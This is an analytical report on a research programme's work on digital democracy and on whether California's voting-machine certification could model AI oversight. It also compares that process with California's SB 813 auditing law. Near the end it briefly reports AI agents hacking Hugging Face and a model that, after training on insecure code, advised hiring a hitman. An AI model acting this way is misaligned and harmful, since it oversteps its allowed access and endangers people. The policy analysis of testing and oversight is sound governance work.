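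Very little about the case is digital. The project came from smart city research and partnered with a smart city office, but it was about hot-water pipes, and people took part face to face, with a recorder and a drawing. The lab is therefore better evidence about participation in general than about digital participation. Meeting in person was probably an advantage for the residents, since nobody needed an account, a good connection or confidence online to take part.

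### Platforms and public debate

One of the programme's starting concerns was whether digital platforms give unheard people a voice or increase polarisation, but it has published no measurements of this. CAIS's list of Bieber's publications covers voting machines, AI regulation, smart cities, heating and the practice of interdisciplinary research, but no study of platforms or online debate.

His contribution here has been talks and panels. In June 2026, for instance, CAIS announced that he would join a forum in Düsseldorf, hosted by the Grimme Institute, on how to moderate public debates about social issues, with shared rules for handling conflict.

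Researchers could test whether platforms give new people a voice by asking those who post about a local dispute whether they had ever spoken at a council meeting or written to a newspaper. They could test whether platforms polarise people by following the same users for several months and checking whether the opinions of heavy users move further apart than those of light users. Data donation, which CAIS promised as one of the programme's methods, would suit both studies.

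Other groups at CAIS work more directly on platforms. Hendrik Heuer's programme on trustworthy AI, a five-year programme launched in April 2024 (CAIS, 2024), aims to develop new social media with their users. The T3D programme, led by Eilders and Majchrzak, deals with public debate.

T3D is the younger of the two. CAIS's *Prof. Dr. Tim A. Majchrzak wird neuer wissenschaftlicher Direktor* (2025), a press release from April, lists three research programmes and a separate research focus on social cohesion in digital media, but does not mention T3D. T3D must have become a programme later, and it probably grew out of this focus, since their questions overlap. Eilders is a communication scholar. Majchrzak, who came to Bochum from the University of Agder in Norway, specialises in information systems and has studied their use in crises.

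Their team studies when opinions diverge or converge, who introduces misinformation into public debate and how to detect it. It also studies where anti-democratic content such as hate speech and racism comes from and how it affects audiences. One CAIS project, the Network for Polarization Research, is developing a theoretical model of how people who already agree can become more extreme. The model combines pressure to conform with each person's wish to stand out. In a group that favours strict climate policy, for example, a member can both fit in and stand out by demanding a slightly stricter policy than everyone else. If others do the same, the whole group shifts without anyone having met an opponent.

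Conformity is also part of Eilders's argument about AI-generated comments under news articles in *Fake News und Desinformation als Herausforderung für die Gesellschaft*. Language models can produce comments in large numbers, and readers may mistake the most visible opinion for the most common one. Those who disagree then become less willing to speak, so on this account fake comments could distort a debate without changing anyone's mind.

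Eilders wants to find out when false information drives two camps apart and when it shifts both to the left or both to the right. She also asks which messages make opinions on both sides more moderate, and whether generative AI could help. CAIS is working on tools that help users check information, but she expects detection and manipulation to improve together, with the better-funded side winning. If she is right, a detection tool would need continuous funding to stay useful.

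These are research aims, and T3D has so far announced conference papers and panels rather than findings. In February 2026, Henri Mütschele and his co-authors were due to present work in Hamburg on how people's news habits relate to the range of arguments they know about climate action in the United States, Spain and Germany. CAIS also announced several T3D contributions to a conference in Cape Town in June, and a panel there on polarisation between and within opposing groups in the German climate debate.

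Majchrzak and Bieber presented the two programmes together on 24 March 2026, in a talk to North Rhine-Westphalia's association of cities. The association's digitalisation working group was meeting in Bochum at ZenDiS, a centre for digital sovereignty in public administration, and mainly discussed that subject, meaning how far authorities control the technology they depend on. The lecture covered the opportunities and risks of digital change, projects from Bieber's programme in areas such as smart cities, and research on dealing with misinformation (CAIS, 2026). Its main message was that democracy in the digital space can succeed only through dialogue, participation and inclusion. This is largely uncontroversial among city officials but offers them little guidance on which software to buy or when to consult residents.

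## Can the rules for voting machines serve as a model for governing AI?

Bieber argues that California's way of approving voting technology could serve, at least in part, as a blueprint for governing AI. He and Anne Goldmann began working towards this idea before the programme started.

### Elections as an algorithm

In 2021 Bieber led a project on AI governance at the University of Duisburg-Essen, and he and Goldmann wrote their policy paper on the subject. His interview that September, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wahlen* (2021), was mainly about how AI might affect elections. He expected deepfakes to make it harder for voters to inform themselves, and wanted people in online discussions to know whether they were dealing with a human. He also suggested that a "digital twin" could use a voter's interests to pick out the relevant parts of the parties' material.

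In their 2023 chapter, the pair asked what governments could learn about AI from elections. According to CAIS's *Contribution to the anthology “Elections are also just an algorithm”* (2023), the first part surveys government programmes on digital change. The second examines how states have regulated the modernisation of elections, a similarly complex process that has so far involved no AI.

A 2021 Verfassungsblog article by Maximilian Steinbeis also makes the comparison in the chapter's title, arguing that German elections follow the model of an algorithm. This is literally true of the rules that convert votes into seats. Bieber extends the idea to the whole arrangement of election law, officials and committees. This broader comparison is a metaphor, as he acknowledges, because a returning officer can use judgement and parliament can change the law.

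The metaphor can mislead, because nobody wrote the rules that a large AI model follows. As the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, a computer finds them by trial and error in training data. The result has hundreds of billions of steps, and researchers cannot yet read it like ordinary code.

### The argument of 2025

*Creating a regulatory ecosystem* (Bieber 2025) contains the fullest version of the argument. Bieber starts from the point that law-making is slow. Governments typically respond to a new technology by appointing a commission, which takes time to set up and to report. By the time parliament has turned the report into law, the technology may have changed. His German examples are a data ethics commission (2018–2019) and a parliamentary commission on AI (2018–2020), which both finished before ChatGPT came out in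 November 2022.

He then describes places that have kept control of election technology as it changed. Estonia, with about a million eligible voters, has offered internet voting since 2005 and has a state electoral office to organise and develop its elections. Brazil's 156 million voters use electronic machines at polling stations, and the Supreme Electoral Court oversees the whole process. IT experts appointed by the parties can review the code a year before the vote, and on election day an independent facility tests machines in a public place. India, with 970 million voters, also uses simple machines that store votes locally, and officials seal the machines until the count. Critics in Brazil and India have complained about possible security breaches and a lack of transparency, but Bieber credits the authorities with moderating these disputes and improving their tests.

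Bieber infers from these cases that standing bodies with technical expertise can control a changing technology by testing it repeatedly under fixed rules. Germany, which has no such electoral authority, has seen little innovation. He uses the term "regulatory ecosystem" for the authorities, testers, companies, watchdog groups and routines that together control a technology. AI regulation could therefore copy this structure, even though the tests would differ.

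Bieber selected countries that had modernised successfully, so the comparison cannot establish that their institutions were the reason. Norway also had a central body in charge of its internet voting trials, but gave them up. Bieber also expects good routines to build trust. Research he cites on Estonia found that trust explains who votes online, but this may only mean that people who already trusted the state were more willing to try it.

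### How California built its system

California is the only detailed case study. After the disputed Florida recount in the 2000 presidential election, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002 to help states modernise their voting equipment. California initially received $195 million. A Voting Modernization Board, which Bieber describes as a direct consequence of the Act, distributes money to the counties.

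The California Secretary of State, whose office runs the state's elections, instead gives the origin as Proposition 41, a $200 million bond that voters approved in March 2002. This is more likely to be right, because Bieber's references include papers from a board meeting in June 2002, four months before the Act became law. The difference matters to anyone hoping to copy the model, because it means Californians had agreed to pay for new equipment before the federal money arrived.

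In the early years, many counties spent their grants on machines that stored votes electronically, often without a paper record. Studies found vulnerabilities, and some systems lost their certification soon after counties introduced them. In September 2005 the state created the Office of Voting Systems Technology Assessment to test and certify voting systems and oversee ballot printing. The office now also covers electronic poll books, which polling staff use to check the voter roll, and software that lets disabled, military and overseas voters mark a ballot at home and print it.

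The state issued its own technical standards in 2014 and set up an election cybersecurity office in 2018, which a joint task force has since replaced. In August 2019 the Secretary of State withdrew approval from every system that had not passed tests against the 2014 standards.

Watchdog groups keep up pressure from outside. The California Voter Foundation has monitored voting technology since the 1990s, and Verified Voting runs a database of the equipment used across the United States. In a comment on an earlier Los Angeles system, Verified Voting welcomed the state's stricter tests but said a gap in the process kept the public from fully understanding how well systems complied.

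### One voting system, from application to approval

Los Angeles County's system, Voting Solutions for All People (VSAP), is a recent example. Voters make their choices on a touchscreen, the machine prints a paper ballot, and separate scanners count it. Under state law, nobody may buy or use a voting system before the state approves it, according to the California Secretary of State's *How to Vote using the Los Angeles County VSAP 2.0 System*.

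The California Secretary of State's *Review and Testing for Certification Process Overview* (2025) divides the procedure into application, preparation, testing, and a final phase with reports, a public hearing and a decision. The county applied for certification of version 4.0 on 30 January 2025. It had to submit the source code, the documentation and two complete working systems. Applicants pay for the tests through an escrow account, and slides from Los Angeles County (2011) put the deposit at $360,000. But the state chooses the testing company, in this case SLI Compliance.

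The California Secretary of State's *Los Angeles County Voting Solutions for All People (VSAP 4.0) Staff Report* (2026) describes the tests. SLI made a "trusted build", a reference copy of the software that the state keeps and distributes. The testers ran six mock elections, and a hand count of 1% of the ballots confirmed each result. The code review found 335 harmless cases of missing or incomplete explanatory comments, and one component that had more privileges than it should.

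In December 2025, SLI's staff tried to break into the system and found expired security certificates and missing patches. The county promised to deal with these in the next release, arguing that the risk was small because the system has no connection to outside networks. In January, 18 temporary workers cast 100 ballots on each of 50 machines. Two ballots jammed, and a few others went in only after several attempts. Finally, six volunteers from the county's accessibility community tried the machines.

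Public.Law's *Elections Code section 19211* requires the state to allow 30 days for public review and hold a hearing before it decides. Speakers could have three minutes each at the hearing on 6 March 2026, according to the California Secretary of State's *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26019* (2026). The state granted conditional approval five days later, more than 13 months after the application. The approval document, which Robinson (2026) circulated in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26058*, requires the county to report all errors, jams and misfeeds after every election in which it uses the system.

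Small changes need approval too. When the county wanted to replace two network switches with different models, the state took nearly three weeks to consent. Its letter, signed by Ando (2026), relied on an evaluation by SLI.

### An AI model in the same process

Suppose a city uses a general-purpose AI model to build a chatbot that answers residents' questions, and the developer updates the model every two months. If the review took as long as it did for VSAP, the developer would have released about six updates before the city was allowed to use the first version. Some reviews take even longer. A voting system that Hart submitted in December 2024 was still awaiting a decision on 1 October 2026, although an electronic poll book was approved in under six months (California Secretary of State, 2026).

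Much of the process would still be useful. The developer could document how it trained and tested the model, the state could hire an independent laboratory, and testers could try to make the chatbot misbehave. Residents could comment at a hearing. The duty to report errors would be especially useful, because some faults will appear only when thousands of people use the chatbot.

The source code review would achieve much less. Bieber concedes that voting technology is mostly static and hardware-based, and usually contains no algorithmic systems. This last point is too strong, since software that reads and counts ballots is algorithmic. For example, VSAP is designed to detect a mark on a postal ballot if it fills at least half of the circle. The important difference from AI is that programmers wrote this rule, so a reviewer can find and check it. A reviewer who read the code that runs an AI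 model would learn little about how the model will answer a question, because its answer depends on what it learned in training.

The chatbot would also be harder to test than a voting machine. A clearly marked ballot has one correct reading, which a hand count can confirm, but residents can phrase their questions in countless ways, and some questions have no single right answer. Testers could still list the questions where mistakes would do the most damage, such as those about benefit deadlines, and set a maximum error rate.

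The most serious difficulty is that California certifies a system that then stays the same. According to the staff report, VSAP is "essentially frozen" once the trusted build exists. Missing patches are tolerable because VSAP is isolated, but the chatbot has to be online, so leaving it unpatched would be dangerous. A city could pay the developer to keep one version available, and repeat the main tests before moving to another. But it could not treat a new version like a new network switch, because further training can change a model's behaviour in areas nobody meant to affect. Hadfield gives the example of a model that, after researchers trained it on insecure computer code, also began advising people unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman.

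Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR used the equivalent of $400,000 in AI processing, paid for by OpenAI, to investigate a single incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The sum is close to the deposit for testing one voting system in 2011, and a leading AI company can afford it more easily than a county can. Albergotti also argues that AI laws go out of date almost at once, and wants rules made by people who are willing to correct their mistakes. This is close to what Bieber admires in California.

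### Who controls the market?

Voting machines are unusually easy to regulate because the state decides which ones may be used. Public authorities buy them for a single purpose, and a manufacturer whose machine fails the tests has no other customers for it in California. A general AI model has many kinds of buyers, who may use it to write software, screen job applicants or get medical advice. Even a thorough test of the city's chatbot would not show that the model behind it was safe for any of these uses.

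Hadfield proposes that governments gain some of this control by requiring developers to register their most advanced models and penalizing businesses that buy access to unregistered ones. If a serious danger came to light, the government could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model. This "off-switch" would work even if the developer were foreign. However, developers would only have to disclose information confidentially to the government, not pass tests or meet safety standards, so registration would be a much weaker check than certification.

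Bieber could have said more about self-driving cars, which he discusses only in a footnote. California's Department of Motor Vehicles developed its rules for testing them through public workshops and several opportunities to comment. These vehicles rely on AI, and their makers update the software. A study of how the department handles those updates would be more relevant to AI governance than another study of voting machines, and would give the argument a second case.

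### Bieber's replies

Bieber argues that the structure can adapt to changing technology if it has repeated testing, stable funding and clear political leadership. He thinks it is worth taking the time for officials, laboratories and outside groups to examine a product repeatedly, and he does not think regulators should always try to be faster.

The history of VSAP supports his point about repeated testing. California has certified several versions since 2018. Its Secretary of State approved version 3.0 but required the next version to encrypt entire disks. Officials could thus accept a weakness in one version and require a fix in the next. The same approach could work for AI if the most important requirements changed more slowly than the models.

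The funding is less stable than Bieber suggests. He describes the Voting Modernization Board as still active, but a transcript from the California Secretary of State (2022) already lists a report on closing its fund, and the agenda for 25 September 2026 included a paper on closing both the fund and the board. Bond money is finite. Certification could continue without it because applicants pay for the tests, but counties would need other money for new equipment.

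California has the advantage of clear leadership because one official is responsible. Bieber suggests that other agencies, such as the state's Department of Technology, could lead on other digital technologies, with the governor's office or the Secretary of State involved where political processes are at stake. But political leaders can damage an oversight body. In July 2026 the California Secretary of State (2026) condemned the abrupt firing of three members of the federal Election Assistance Commission, which Bieber had compared to the electoral authorities of Estonia and Brazil. California does its own certification, so it is less exposed than states that rely on laboratories approved by the commission.

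### Sandboxes and California's new law

Bieber sees similarities between California's certification process and a regulatory sandbox, in which a few selected companies may temporarily test a new product under supervision and under relaxed or adapted rules. In both, officials and companies can sort out problems before a product reaches the public. But California applies its full standards to every applicant, which makes its process closer to the approval of a new medicine.

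The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes, which Bieber expects to help new regulators test their own routines. This is plausible, since an authority that has never examined an AI system could learn from a few willing companies. But sandboxes are temporary, so some other body would have to check the product after later updates. The Act also illustrates the delay that worries Bieber, because when he wrote the article, Germany had yet to make a final decision on which national authority would be responsible for it.

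California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The law creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for approving them and procedures for withdrawing approval. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

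A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that date, unregistered auditors may not audit compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

SB 813 is much weaker than the rules for voting systems because its assessments are voluntary. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), specifies that developers need not hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit before releasing a model.

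| | Voting systems in California | AI models under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone test the product first? | Yes | No |
| Who chooses the tester? | The state | The company |
| Who pays? | The applicant, through escrow | The company may pay the tester directly |
| Who decides whether people may use it? | The Secretary of State | SB 813 leaves this to the company |
| Do changes need approval? | Yes | No |

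The law forbids auditors from accepting payment that depends on their findings. But a company that expects a harsh report could still hire a different auditor, whereas a voting machine manufacturer must accept the tester the state selects. The main incentive to undergo an audit may come from the courts. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

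OpenAI supported both laws and called for national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. This objection would apply even more strongly to Bieber's model. A county can buy a voting system built for California alone, as Los Angeles did, but a developer that sells one AI model worldwide would have trouble meeting different mandatory tests in every state. SB 813 reduces the problem by requiring the agency to follow existing standards where practicable.

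Government is a more promising place to start, because the state is the customer there. German authorities could adopt several of California's rules by writing them into their contracts. They could require a supplier to keep the tested version available, report errors, and submit major updates for retesting before officials use them. In March 2026 Bieber was on a panel about AI in public administration at the congress of the IT Planning Council, through which Germany's federal and state governments coordinate their IT.
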